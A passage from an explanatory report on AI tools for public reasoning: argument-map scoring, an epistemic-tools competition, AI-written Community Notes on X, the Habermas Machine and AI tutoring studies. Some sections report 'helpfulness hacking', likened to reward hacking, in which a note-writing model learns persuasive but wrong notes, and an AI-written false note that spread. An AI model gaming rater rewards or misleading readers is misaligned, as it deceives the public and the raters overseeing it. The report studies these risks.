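In the egg example, the two attackers have a combined strength of 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The only supporter has a strength of 0.8, which is 0.1 more. The claim's score therefore moves from 0.5 a tenth of the way to 1, which gives 0.55. On a deeper map, the software starts with the arguments at the bottom and works upwards.

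Small changes to the map can matter more than the arguments themselves:

| Change to the egg map | Final strength of the claim |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.55 |
| The claim starts at 0.2 | 0.28 |
| The claim starts at 0.9 | 0.91 |
| Someone adds the bacon reply, with a strength of 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Someone enters the last objection twice in different words | 0.475 |

The starting strength has by far the largest effect here. Two people who agree about every argument on the map could finish at 0.28 and 0.91 because they began with different opinions of the claim. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues* (2026) suggests reading a starting strength as the confidence in an argument before any other argument has influenced it. Either a person or a language model can supply this confidence, and the rule accepts any value.

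The duplicate objection shows another weakness, which is that the formula for combining arguments treats every argument as new evidence. It does so because it is the formula for the chance that at least one of several independent events will happen. Two newspaper reports of one study would count twice, although Goldman's calculation shows that an adviser who merely repeats another adds nothing. Somebody has to notice the repetition and merge the two entries.

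*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* calls a claim's final strength "dialectical", meaning its strength after the debate on the map. A final strength of 0.55 does not mean the claim has a 55 percent chance of being true. To use the number as a probability, someone would have to check whether claims that score about 0.55 turn out to be true about 55 percent of the time. The number also does not show how much evidence there is. A claim stays at its starting strength whether it has one feeble argument on each side or equally strong research on both.

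The calculation is still useful because it is predictable. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024), which applies these maps to claim checking with language models, notes that DF-QuAD is deterministic, so the same map and starting strengths always give the same score. If an official and an AI adviser get different scores, they must have used different starting strengths, arguments or links, and they can look for the difference. An official who just asks a chatbot how confident it is has nothing similar to inspect.

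### Learning to map and reading someone else's map

Most of the evidence that mapping improves reasoning comes from teaching. In a 2018 paper, Simon Cullen and colleagues described a 12-week seminar at Princeton in which students used software to map the arguments in short extracts from philosophy papers. Seminar students improved on logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test by 0.71 standard deviations more than a comparison group. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would move an average student past about three-quarters of their peers. Graders who did not know who had taken the seminar also gave its students' essays higher marks.

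The gain is large for a single course, but the maps may not account for all of it. The researchers did not assign students to the seminar at random, so its students may have differed from the others in ways that affected how much they improved. Seminar students also received individual feedback on weekly exercises, which would probably help with any method. Teachers who take up an unusual technique also tend to be enthusiastic about it, and a school would not get that enthusiasm by making mapping compulsory.

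AI could now do much of the drawing. Bhatia, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Sensemaking*, present a design in which three AI agents work with students who are writing about a shared question. In their example, the question is whether collaborative documents are more effective than editing by one person after another:

1. A student writes that collaborative documents can be very confusing, especially spreadsheets with many rows and columns.
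2. An agent called the Socratic Guide asks whether the confusion comes from the collaboration or from the complexity of spreadsheets, and whether change tracking would solve the problem.
3. A second agent, the Reflector, turns the text into a personal map, which shows that the student has given a reason but no evidence for it.
4. The student revises the text and cites a study. The student cannot reply to the Guide directly, so the only way to answer its questions is to improve the argument.
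5. Once the student submits the text, a third agent, the Curator, adds it to a map of the whole class's arguments, merges near-duplicates, and keeps links to the original posts.

Bhatia and colleagues want the agents to work like a coach, so that students keep the skill after they stop using the software. They propose the design and leave measuring learning gains to later work. The Princeton result is a poor guide to what a trial would find, because the Reflector does the task that the seminar students practised, which was finding the claims in a text and working out how they connect. Students might still learn other things from the Guide's questions.

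The earlier research that Bhatia and colleagues cite is closer to their design but inconclusive. In one study, people who brainstormed with AI agents that organised the discussion into issues and positions each produced more ideas and were less hesitant to contribute than people who brainstormed without them, though more ideas are not necessarily better ideas. In another, chatbots that debated with undergraduates improved the students' argumentation skills, but a debating chatbot can help without an argument map.

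Whether mapping teaches anything may not matter much for the official who has a month to judge an AI model. The official needs to understand one case well enough to find its weak points, and would probably read a map that someone else had drawn. The classroom results are about people who make maps, so they support this use only indirectly.

### Why people seldom drew maps by hand

In *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest* (Lewis, 2026), Bruce Lewis, who develops an argument-mapping website called HowTruthful, calls making argument maps tedious, even though rating the finished statements is easy. People usually explain their views in essays or videos. To map one, somebody has to cut it into individual statements, turn its questions into claims that people can dispute, and decide which statements argue for or against which others. Each statement must also make sense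 on its own, so "It looks blue" has to become "The sky looks blue."

Mapping the arguments in a large controversy takes a lot of work. In early 2024, two men staked $100,000 each on a debate about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, each of the two judges spent about 100 hours on it for a $5,000 fee. The judges had the help of two well-prepared debaters, and they only had to reach a verdict, without producing a map that strangers could use.

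Language models are good at splitting up and rewording text, so they remove most of the clerical work of argument mapping. Students can now build a basic mapping tool in a competition of a few days. University of Florida's *UF student hackers enter Plato's cave for first place win* (2025) describes a prize-winning program that breaks a document into factual and logical claims, draws them as a flowchart, and sends AI agents to check them online. This fits Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden's argument that building the tools will soon be the easy part.

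Other obstacles remain. In the essay *A full epistemic stack*, staff of the Future of Life Foundation, writing in a personal capacity, acknowledge that many overambitious projects of this kind have achieved very little. They suggest that the biggest difficulty is getting people to use the tools. They also blame some failures on rigid designs that made users assign explicit probabilities or follow rules that ignored the context. Two readers raised objections that making maps easier to make does not address: one doubted that most people would leave TikTok for a more wholesome alternative, and the other complained that projects claiming to improve public reasoning had usually ended up serving a political agenda.

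### The epistemic stack

Instead of expecting the public to read maps, the essay proposes shared records that news sites, search tools and AI assistants could draw on in the background, much as a weather app uses measurements that its users never see. The "stack" is a set of layers, each of which can work with different versions of the others.

The bottom layer, ingestion, collects material and records where it came from. For an article warning about eggs, it would store the author, the date and the study behind the warning. In some cases it could add cryptographic proof that a document came from its supposed source.

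The middle layer, structure, records how claims are related. This includes where a claim came from. The article may cite a press release, which summarises a study, which relies on a survey of what people remember eating. The layer also covers the wider argument, including letters that criticised the study and later research that conflicted with it. The essay points out that even academic citations often refer to an entire book in support of one sentence, so tracing claims properly would help researchers too.

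Assessment is the top layer, where somebody decides what to believe. The essay proposes keeping it separate from the other layers because people have different and sometimes good reasons for trusting different sources. One reader may discount every study that egg producers paid for, while another judges those studies only by their methods. They could still share a record of who paid for which study and what it found.

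In the egg calculation, the arguments and links belong to the structure layer, and the starting strengths belong to the assessment layer. People who disagree about eggs might still agree on the structure. If software stored only the final 0.55, it would mix the two layers, and the next user would receive someone else's opinions along with the evidence.

The boundary is less clear than the essay implies, because making a map already requires judgments about the evidence. A person has to decide which studies are relevant and whether two objections are different enough to count separately. The essay partly addresses this by suggesting that several organisations could maintain competing records, like public libraries with different collections, and that anyone could criticise or add to them. It also says that checking, including by people who want to find mistakes, can limit the number of invented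 sources.

### Three cases for the competition

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which funds work on epistemic tools, ran a competition in 2026 to find AI methods that could supply parts of the stack. FLF's *Lab leaks, black holes and eggs* offered about $200,000 in prizes and invited entries until 19 July. Entrants could submit a working tool, a written method or an improvement to one layer. They could also send a plan by 21 June for early comments.

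FLF chose three cases that are difficult in different ways:

- The origin of COVID-19 is a bitter dispute with a vast amount of evidence. The judges of the 2024 debate both decided firmly that the virus came from animals, but the argument has continued.
- Whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, could create a black hole that destroys the Earth is a question on which scientists agree. The task is to find out what their confidence depends on, and which part of the case is weakest.
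- Whether eggs are good for people is vague. An investigator first has to decide which people, how many eggs, and compared with what other food.

The COVID-19 case shows why FLF wanted more than another set of calculations. Six independent analyses used Bayesian reasoning, the mathematics of updating beliefs on evidence, and their results spanned 23 orders of magnitude. Analysts can end up that far apart without anyone making an absurd mistake, because their disagreements multiply. If two analysts differ by a factor of ten on each of 23 pieces of evidence, always in the same direction, their results will differ by 23 orders of magnitude. Rootclaim, the company whose founder argued for a laboratory origin and lost, uses Bayesian reasoning and had hoped it would overcome normal human bias. A shared map could have shown which pieces of evidence accounted for most of the gap, though it would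 not have made the analysts agree.

Rootclaim also complained that the live debate favoured whoever had memorised more facts. That is a reasonable argument for a written map, which readers can consult at their own pace and correct later.

### What the judges looked for

The competition's *Judging Criteria* list seven qualities:

1. The entry helps a thoughtful person reason better about the case.
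2. The method works on other kinds of questions.
3. Other teams can reuse and extend the results.
4. The method improves with better models, more computing power or more contributors.
5. The entry explains the method and its uncertainties clearly enough for others to repeat and criticise it.
6. The results hold up against biased readers and sources that try to mislead.
7. The entry changes how the judges think about the problem.

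An entry could win a top prize by doing very well on a few of these. On the first, it had to be meaningfully better than an ordinary AI research tool or a careful investigation with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This standard is sensible because a map isn't worth the trouble if it adds nothing to the report an official could already get in ten minutes. The criteria also called for judges to try the tools themselves and to prefer a clear method with a rough prototype to a polished product that nobody could understand.

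The fourth quality conflicts with the reason for building these tools. The criteria favour methods that do not depend on any single step designed for a human, since people are slow and the supply of AI labour is growing. But removing every human step to scale up also removes the points where a person might notice a mistake. The judges faced a small version of this problem. They had a reading budget of about ten pages per entry, and the rules let them use AI to decide which parts deserved their attention.

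Prizes were $5,000 to $15,000 for "promising" entries, up to $35,000 for "strong" ones and up to $50,000 for "transformative" ones. On 1 October, FLF announced that it had awarded more than $200,000 and was still investing in the field. It had also said that it hoped to use the tools in its own decisions, which could affect millions of dollars a year.

### HowTruthful and the division of labour

Lewis won $5,000, the smallest award in the lowest tier, for additions to HowTruthful. The website displays one statement at a time, with a five-point scale for rating how true it is and a list of arguments for and against it. Clicking an argument opens a page for it in the same format. Readers can keep clicking until they reach a statement they feel able to judge, then work back up.

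Lewis had always refused to put AI into HowTruthful, on the grounds that people should make the final judgment about what is true. The competition separated an argument's structure from its assessment, which meant AI could help with the structure without judging what is true. Lewis wrote instructions that a user can give to their own AI agent. The agent reads a document or watches a YouTube video, extracts the statements, rewrites them so that each makes sense alone, and arranges them as pros and cons. For a video, it links each statement to the moment when the speaker made it. The user can check and change the result before importing it, and only people do the rating.

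This is close to the arrangement that worked best for beginners in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, where the AI found quotations and people drew the conclusion. The links make it practical to check that a speaker made a statement. They are less useful for checking whether the agent left out the speaker's best argument, because the user would have to watch the whole video.

The judges disagreed about the interface, according to comments Lewis quotes. Some found its simplicity "charming and appealing," and FLF suggested that more back-end work could turn the entry from a personal tool into one for many users. Lewis thinks FLF suggested this because the entry stored everything on the user's own device. Lewis has since let paying users publish a whole argument tree with one click. Others can then add their own ratings to it, much as the stack's designers intended.

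The split over the interface also suggests how uncertain the results are. FLF's first criterion was whether an entry helps people reason better, but judges assessed this by trying the tools and forming an opinion, not by comparing people who had a tool with similar people who lacked it. Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* describes a separate event for building such tools, where a speaker asked what evidence would show that a tool makes people think better and is more than "a fun UI with knobs to play with." A prize from experienced judges with a demanding baseline is some evidence, but it is much weaker than the evidence for debate or for AI forecasters, where researchers could count right answers.

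### A weak case on a tidy map

Critics of argument maps worry that neat boxes and arrows can make a poor argument look sound. This can happen without dishonesty. In the example from *Guided Sensemaking*, the student wrote that collaborative documents "can be" confusing, especially large spreadsheets. The Reflector recorded the claim as "Collaborative editing is confusing." The claim lost both the hedge and the emphasis on spreadsheets, so anyone who saw only the map would think the student had said something stronger. FLF warns against this in its criteria by asking for work that "doesn't sand off uncertainty."

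Missing arguments are harder to notice. A blank space under a claim could mean that nobody has a good objection or that nobody looked for one, and DF-QuAD treats both cases the same. Most of the studies Elicit missed had already been lost by the time users saw its tidy table, and an argument map built from the same search would have the same gaps.

Ought's experiment with film reviews partly tests the worry, because its judges saw arguments that experts had broken into steps. The judges accepted very few false claims, so breaking a case into steps did not generally make bad cases pass. However, they could read attempted rebuttals, and they rejected many true claims. They also overlooked gaps between steps. An arrow on a map can hide the same sort of gap, because it marks one claim as supporting another without showing how.

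The experiment by Jain and colleagues is less reassuring, because a map with a computed strength at the top resembles the verdicts that led raters to accept wrong answers. It would probably be safer to show readers the number only after they had read the arguments and made their own estimate. HowTruthful avoids the problem by having no AI ratings, but readers have to do more work.

A more direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could take a weak case, leave out one decisive objection, and show it to some people as a map and to others as an essay of the same length. They could then count how many in each group noticed that something was wrong. In another version, they could instruct an AI to make the map misleading, as in the adversarial experiment that Finnveden proposed for forecasts. If the map's readers did worse than the essay's, an official would be better off with the essay, even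 if the map was much easier to follow.

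## AI-written Community Notes and the Habermas Machine

An argument map suits readers willing to study a case, but most people who see a disputed claim online give it a few seconds, and many distrust whoever corrects it. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, shows a correction only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind, drafts statements that a divided group might accept. Neither is meant to check AI systems, so they are the clearest examples of what critics call civic technology.

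### How a note wins approval

Twitter (now X) began testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Contributors attach short notes to posts they think are misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An early version recommended a note if 84 percent of its ratings were favourable. Outside researchers pointed out that a large enough organised group could abuse this rule.

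Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the replacement that Twitter's staff had developed. It predicts the rating that a user u will give a note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ,

where

- μ is a constant that reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful;
- iᵤ is the rater's leniency;
- iₙ is the note's own helpfulness;
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, so their product is positive when the two lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways.

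The software starts with no information about anyone's politics. It finds the values that best fit all the ratings, and it assigns similar viewpoint values to people who consistently rate notes alike. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include X staff, gives the same formula.

Approval depends mainly on iₙ. X's guide to the algorithm gives 0.40 as the usual cut-off, with adjustments for some notes. On its help page, X says more simply that enough contributors from different points of view must rate the note helpful.

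To see how this affects a one-sided note, suppose 100 equally lenient people rate three notes. Ninety have a viewpoint of +1, ten have a viewpoint of −1, and the constant is 0.4.

| Note | Helpful ratings from the 90 | Helpful ratings from the 10 | Overall approval | Viewpoint fₙ | Score iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Lopsided | 90 | 5 | 95% | 0.25 | 0.35 |
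| Shared | 81 | 9 | 90% | 0 | 0.50 |

For the partisan note, the formula predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for the majority and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for the minority, which matches the ratings exactly. The note's viewpoint explains most of its popularity, so little is left for iₙ. The shared note has the same overall approval but passes easily. The lopsided note is the most popular of the three but fails because half of the minority rejected it.

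The real calculation also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings, as Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) explain in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*. The software subtracts the constant, the rater's leniency and the effect of viewpoints from each rating, then divides the sum of the remainders by the number of ratings plus a fixed penalty. If the remainders average 0.5 and the penalty is 5, a note scores 0.33 after ten ratings and 0.45 after fifty, so it would fail at first and pass later.

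This caution makes the system slow. Research cited in *Needs More Ratings* (2026) found that notes tended to appear after about 80 percent of a post's engagement had happened, and that 91 percent of posts with a proposed note never showed one. X hoped AI could supply more notes, and sooner.

### Letting AI write the notes

X opened Community Notes writing to automated accounts as a test in July 2025 and admitted the first AI writer on 2 September. AI systems may propose notes, but only people may rate them.

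One of the earliest belonged to Nathan Young, who tells the story as nathanpmyoung, in *World's First AI Community Note*. Young had money from the investor Jaan Tallinn and from the Future of Life Foundation, which later ran the evidence competition. The bot worked in five steps:

1. X passed on a post for which enough users had requested a note.
2. Perplexity, an AI search service, looked for relevant articles and summarised them.
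3. Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, drafted one.
4. The bot opened the page that the draft cited and checked that it supported the note.
5. Further filters removed notes on sarcastic posts, notes that mostly agreed with the post, and notes claiming that something had not happened.

The last filter addressed the model's persistent tendency to declare things false after seeing only a few search results. Young's instructions give the example of a rumour that Donald Trump had died. Instead of calling the rumour false, a good note says only that Trump was seen golfing on 29 August, according to Reuters.

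Young describes the bot's note as the first AI-written one that the public approved, and reports that a lead engineer at X credited it as the first. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, X staff Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) cite Young's post as the work of an independent developer and give the date X admitted its first AI writer, but they do not name that writer. The claim to be first therefore rests mainly on Young's account, though nothing in the paper contradicts it.

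X makes AI writers earn their place. A new one submits 50 practice notes, and software checks that the links work, that the notes are not abusive, and that they address the post's claims without giving opinions. After that, the number of notes a writer may publish depends on its hit rate,

(approved notes − rejected notes) / all notes,

which leaves out recent notes that too few people have rated. A hit rate of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows 500. Human notes that attract enough attention win approval 10.4 percent of the time and rejection 9.0 percent, a hit rate of only 1.4 percent. An AI writer with that record could publish about five notes a day.

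By June 2026, the most productive writer by far was the Community Writer, a program run by SpaceXAI, the company behind X and the Grok models. It operates under the same quotas as everyone else. Over four weeks, it wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those X displayed.

People still cast the deciding votes on these notes, but AI makes nearly every choice before that. In the four weeks that Miller and colleagues studied, the largest feed of candidate posts contained 682,889 posts. A model discarded 83 percent of them based on its predictions of which posts would end up with a successful note. The Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 of the rest, and other models rejected most of the drafts. The program submitted notes on 8,981 posts, or about one in 76 of those in the feed, and raters approved notes on 946.

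Raters can catch a bad note but cannot easily notice when a post should have had one. The model that discards posts removed about a quarter of the posts in the feed that had successful human-written notes. Anyone can still write a note on a post the AI skips, so the system needs human writers partly to find the posts it should not have skipped.

### Whether AI notes are better

The two largest outside comparisons seem to contradict each other. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street Institute, covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, of which AI wrote 31,464. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

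| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Share displayed, R Street Institute | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share approved among notes that got a verdict, R Street Institute | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Share displayed, Li and Bakker | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Average score from people who rated every note on a post, Li and Bakker | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The R Street Institute's comparison favours AI because of which posts each group writes about. AI writers mostly receive posts that users have already flagged, where other people are likely to want a note. Human contributors can write about anything, including obscure posts that will never attract ten ratings. Li and Bakker's first comparison is biased against AI. Their AI writer had to wait for users to flag a post, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22,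 which lowers the AI's scores even if its notes are just as good.

Li and Bakker's comparison of people who rated every note on a post is the fairest of the four, and it shows a small advantage for AI notes. When someone rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they rated them the same 71 percent of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8 percent of the time, and preferred the human note 13.2 percent of the time. Raters across the political spectrum tended to rate the AI notes higher, though the difference was smallest among those who leaned right.

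Raters' comments help explain the preference. They were more likely to credit AI notes with good sources and neutral language, and less likely to call them argumentative. Li and Bakker's AI writer often cited Reuters, while people most often linked to other posts on X. But raters who disliked an AI note were more likely to say that the post hadn't needed one. The R Street Institute describes a case in which an AI correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke.

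None of these figures measures accuracy directly. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97 percent of them entirely accurate, but it appeared in 2024, before AI could write notes. Helpfulness ratings are a reasonable substitute if raters follow the links. But language models are good at tone, so raters who judge by tone could rate a fluent but wrong note as helpful.

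The R Street Institute found that AI-written and human-written notes waited almost equally long for a verdict after being written, with medians of 6.0 and 6.3 hours. AI saves more time by writing notes sooner, which became easier when X gave the better AI writers access to posts with fewer requests. In June 2026, half the posts in the largest feed arrived within about three hours of publication, compared with ten hours for the smallest feed. When the Community Writer and someone else both wrote a note that stayed up, the Community Writer was first 60 percent of the time.

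### What happened to the human writers

*An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, November 2025) reported that an automated account with the pseudonym Zesty Walnut Grackle had published 1,143 notes since September, more than anyone else, and that raters had found 174 of them helpful. At that point, AI was not replacing human contributors. According to the trade publication Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes at X, replied that people clearly valued the notes.

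Miller and colleagues describe AI writing as adding to human work. The number of notes X displays each day rose 86 percent between September 2025 and September 2026. The R Street Institute also found that people kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew.

A rough calculation from X's own figures, however, suggests that fewer human notes reached the public. If the Community Writer still supplied 52 percent of displayed notes in September, everyone else supplied 48 percent of a total that was 1.86 times its old size, or 89 percent of the original number. Some of those notes came from other AI systems, so the number of displayed human notes would have fallen by more than a tenth. People may be writing about as much as before but getting fewer notes displayed, perhaps because an AI note appeared first.

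Miller and colleagues interpret the overlap more favorably. Of the posts with an approved note, 42 percent had notes only from AI, which they take to mean that human contributors saw the AI note, thought it good enough and did not write another. Some probably did, but others may never have seen the post or may have stopped looking for posts to correct, and the data would look the same in each case.

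Participation was already weakening for other reasons. Indicator found that the number of people writing at least one note a month fell by 8.4 percent in 2025. It also described research finding that requests, notes and ratings declined in the three months after X launched its Grok chatbot, which users can ask whether a post is true. Some of the researchers suspect that people use chatbots instead of Community Notes, though the timing does not prove that Grok caused the decline.

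Losing raters would do more damage than losing writers, because AI can write notes but X's rules bar it from rating them. Li and colleagues warned in 2025 that a flood of AI notes could overwhelm human raters. To reduce this burden, the Community Writer deletes a note as soon as its early ratings look poor, sometimes after only three. Its notes used 22 percent of all ratings and made up 52 percent of the notes displayed. However, early deletion lets a few raters eliminate a note before a wider group has seen it.

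### How someone could capture the notes

A group could try to control Community Notes by joining the raters. The ranking formula makes this harder than simple voting would, but Goyal and colleagues point out that the software treats new raters as politically neutral until they have rated enough notes to show a pattern. The formula also gives great weight to approval from people who do not share a note's viewpoint, so a set of new accounts could have more influence than known partisans.

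Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose past ratings, after adjusting for viewpoint, agree with the scores that notes eventually received. They tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Their version needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy, and simulated attacks changed its scores much less. The method might also reduce the influence of a specialist who is right when most raters are wrong, because it checks raters only against other ratings.

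The supply of notes is easier to capture. Community Notes won trust partly because the platform did not decide which notes appeared, but the platform's owner now writes more than half of those that do. SpaceXAI has published the Community Writer's code and restricts it to the public interface that other AI writers use. These safeguards let outsiders look for a political slant in the notes it proposes, but they would find it much harder to judge whether its choice of which posts to ignore is slanted.

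Training adds a subtler risk. SpaceXAI trained one of its writing models on notes that raters had found helpful, and Li and colleagues had proposed going further by rewarding a model for the score its notes were predicted to get from raters with different views. They also warned that a model could learn to write notes that are persuasive, neutral in tone and wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking". This would be the same kind of reward hacking that Kenton and colleagues saw with an AI judge, and human raters who have only a minute are unlikely to be harder to fool than that judge.

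Li and colleagues suggest helping raters resist by showing them an AI debate about each note. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, quotations helped the beginners more than opposing cases did, so X could start by showing each note beside the sentence it relies on.

A note can also do harm without being approved, because contributors can see proposed notes before voting ends. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Zesty Walnut Grackle wrote a false note about the No Kings protests against Trump. Raters never approved it, but a screenshot spread and a US senator took up the claim. People who see a screenshot may not know whether the note was approved.

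Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, told Meta's Oversight Board that X had not dealt with concerns about slow notes, its failure to prioritise the most harmful claims, or its dependence on independent fact-checkers. The last problem may be getting worse, because Meta has stopped paying for outside fact-checking in the US while it builds its own version of Community Notes. AI writers often cite professional fact-checkers such as Snopes and PolitiFact, and they will have less to cite if fewer professionals do the original research.

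### How the Habermas Machine drafts common ground

In Community Notes, people judge a finished note, while the Habermas Machine also uses people's objections to improve the text. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described the Habermas Machine in *Science* in 2024 and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that people can reach agreement through fair discussion among equals. Bakker later worked on AI-written Community Notes.

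Take a group of five people who disagree about lowering the voting age to 16:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model reads all five opinions and drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. The software treats these predicted rankings as votes and picks the drafts that do best.
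5. The five people read the leading drafts, rank them, and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The language model uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the process runs again until the group chooses a final statement.

The simulated vote in the fourth step uses the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs and picks the one that beats every other, if there is one. This protects minorities less than the name "common ground" suggests. Suppose that in a group of five, three members rank a statement in favour of voting at 16 first, a compromise second and a statement against it last, while the other two rank them in reverse. The statement in favour beats each of the others by three votes to two and wins. The Community Notes formula would give a low score to a text that pleased one side and annoyed the other.

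The criticisms gave the minority some influence. The researchers compared the wording of the statements with that of the original opinions and found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In the main test, participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. Outside judges also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. The mediators were other participants, not professionals, and received a bonus for writing statements that the group liked. The result therefore shows only that the system can write a slightly better summary than a motivated amateur. Unlike a human mediator, though, it could do so for thousands of groups at once.

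Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average during the process. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people selected to represent the UK population.

The Habermas Machine cannot keep a discussion on topic or check facts, as the researchers acknowledged. If all five opinions rest on the same false belief about how 16-year-olds vote, the final statement will probably repeat it. Melanie Garson, a specialist in conflict resolution at University College London, worried that some minorities would be too small to influence a statement that affected them badly. Garson also noted that participants had no chance to explain their feelings, which is one way people in a dispute come to sympathise with each other.

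Whoever runs the system could bias the result, because they choose the question, the language model and the model that predicts preferences. Participants see only a few of the drafts, so if every draft leaned slightly one way, they would vote for the least objectionable one and might leave believing that the group had reached its own view. They have some protection because they can object to what a statement says or leaves out. Letting them add their own drafts to the vote would give them more protection.

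X uses a similar cycle on live posts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, in which a language model drafts a note, people rate it and suggest changes, and the model revises it. The cycle repeats until the note's rating is stable or two weeks have passed. Collaborative Notes has some of the protection that the Habermas Machine lacks, because a note needs sources and approval from both sides.

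Polis, an older deliberation tool that Taiwan used in a 2015 consultation about Uber, relies much less on AI. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on those of others. As Wojcik and colleagues explain, Polis sorts voters into groups with similar opinions and then promotes statements that do well in every group. It scores each statement roughly by multiplying the share of each group that agrees, so a statement with 95 percent support in one group and 20 percent in another scores 0.19, while one with 65 percent in both scores 0.42. Since people write all the statements, nobody has to trust an AI's summary of their views. But a good compromise may never appear if no participant writes it.

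Researchers are now trying to give AI other roles in such discussions. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook in which one team designs an assistant that checks facts, points out contradictions and helps citizens build arguments. Another team asks whether language models can weigh a set of reasons as consistently as human deliberators do. A fact-checking assistant could fill the largest gap in the Habermas Machine, though participants would need a way to tell when it was wrong.

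### Agreeing more or understanding more

People can converge because they have learned something, because a well-written statement made a compromise sound attractive, or because they saw where the majority was heading. Neither the eight-point rise in agreement nor the ratings of how informative the statements were show which of these happened. Researchers could test for learning by asking participants, before and after deliberation, to state the other side's best argument and answer factual questions on the topic. But few questions about the voting age have known answers that would show whether people had moved towards the truth, as the COVID-19 claims in Rahman and colleagues' debate experiment did.

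The evidence on this point is better for Community Notes. Wojcik and colleagues in effect showed notes to a random half of their survey respondents, then asked everyone whether they agreed with the claims in misleading posts. People who saw notes that the algorithm had selected were less likely to agree, and the effect was about as large as in recent large studies of professional fact-checks. Notes also change behaviour. Miller and colleagues cite a finding that reposts fall by 46 percent after a note appears.

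Even so, a note corrects only one post. If it has a good link, readers can check the correction themselves, which is more than a chatbot's bare verdict offers. It does not teach them to judge the next post, and it could make them careless if they come to assume that posts without notes are accurate. Most posts that somebody has tried to correct show no note.

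## What happens to people's own reasoning when they rely on AI

Supporters of epistemic tools offer them as a defence against epistemic dependence, but a tool that people use every day could also make them more dependent. One way to find out is to test people after taking the tool away, which the trial of forecasting assistants did not do. Most of the evidence comes from students learning with AI tutors and from doctors who examine patients with AI help. The students' results show whether AI gets in the way of learning a skill, while the doctors' results show whether people lose a skill they already have.

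### Practising with answers or with hints

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested AI tutors on nearly a thousand mathematics students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on a set of problems, and then they took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. The researchers assigned about 50 classes to one of three kinds of practice:

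- students in the control group used their textbook and notes;
- students with "GPT Base" could also ask GPT-4 anything through an ordinary chat window;
- students with "GPT Tutor" used the same model, but with hidden instructions to give hints and not the answer. Teachers had also supplied it with the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the results from which these approximate scores out of 100 follow:

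| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than the control group on practice problems and 17 percent lower on the exam. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no measurable difference to exam scores. People's performance with a tool can therefore be a poor guide to what they have learned from it.

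GPT Base gave the right answer only 51 percent of the time, so it might have taught students bad methods. If so, they should have done worst on exam problems that resembled the ones it usually got wrong. Bastani and colleagues found no significant sign of this for errors of logic, which were by far the most common kind. Students' most common message to the chatbot was "What is the answer?", and the researchers think students did worse on the exam mainly because they had used it as a crutch.

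The students did not notice the harm. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they would have without it. A company that judged a reasoning tool by asking users whether it had improved their thinking could easily make the same mistake.

The trial covered one subject at one school, and each exam came right after the practice. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, adds that chatbots were still a novelty in autumn 2023, when the trial took place. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and was instructed to give hints. The analysis of errors suggests that the hints mattered more, but the researchers did not test the two changes separately.

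### Tutors over weeks and whole terms

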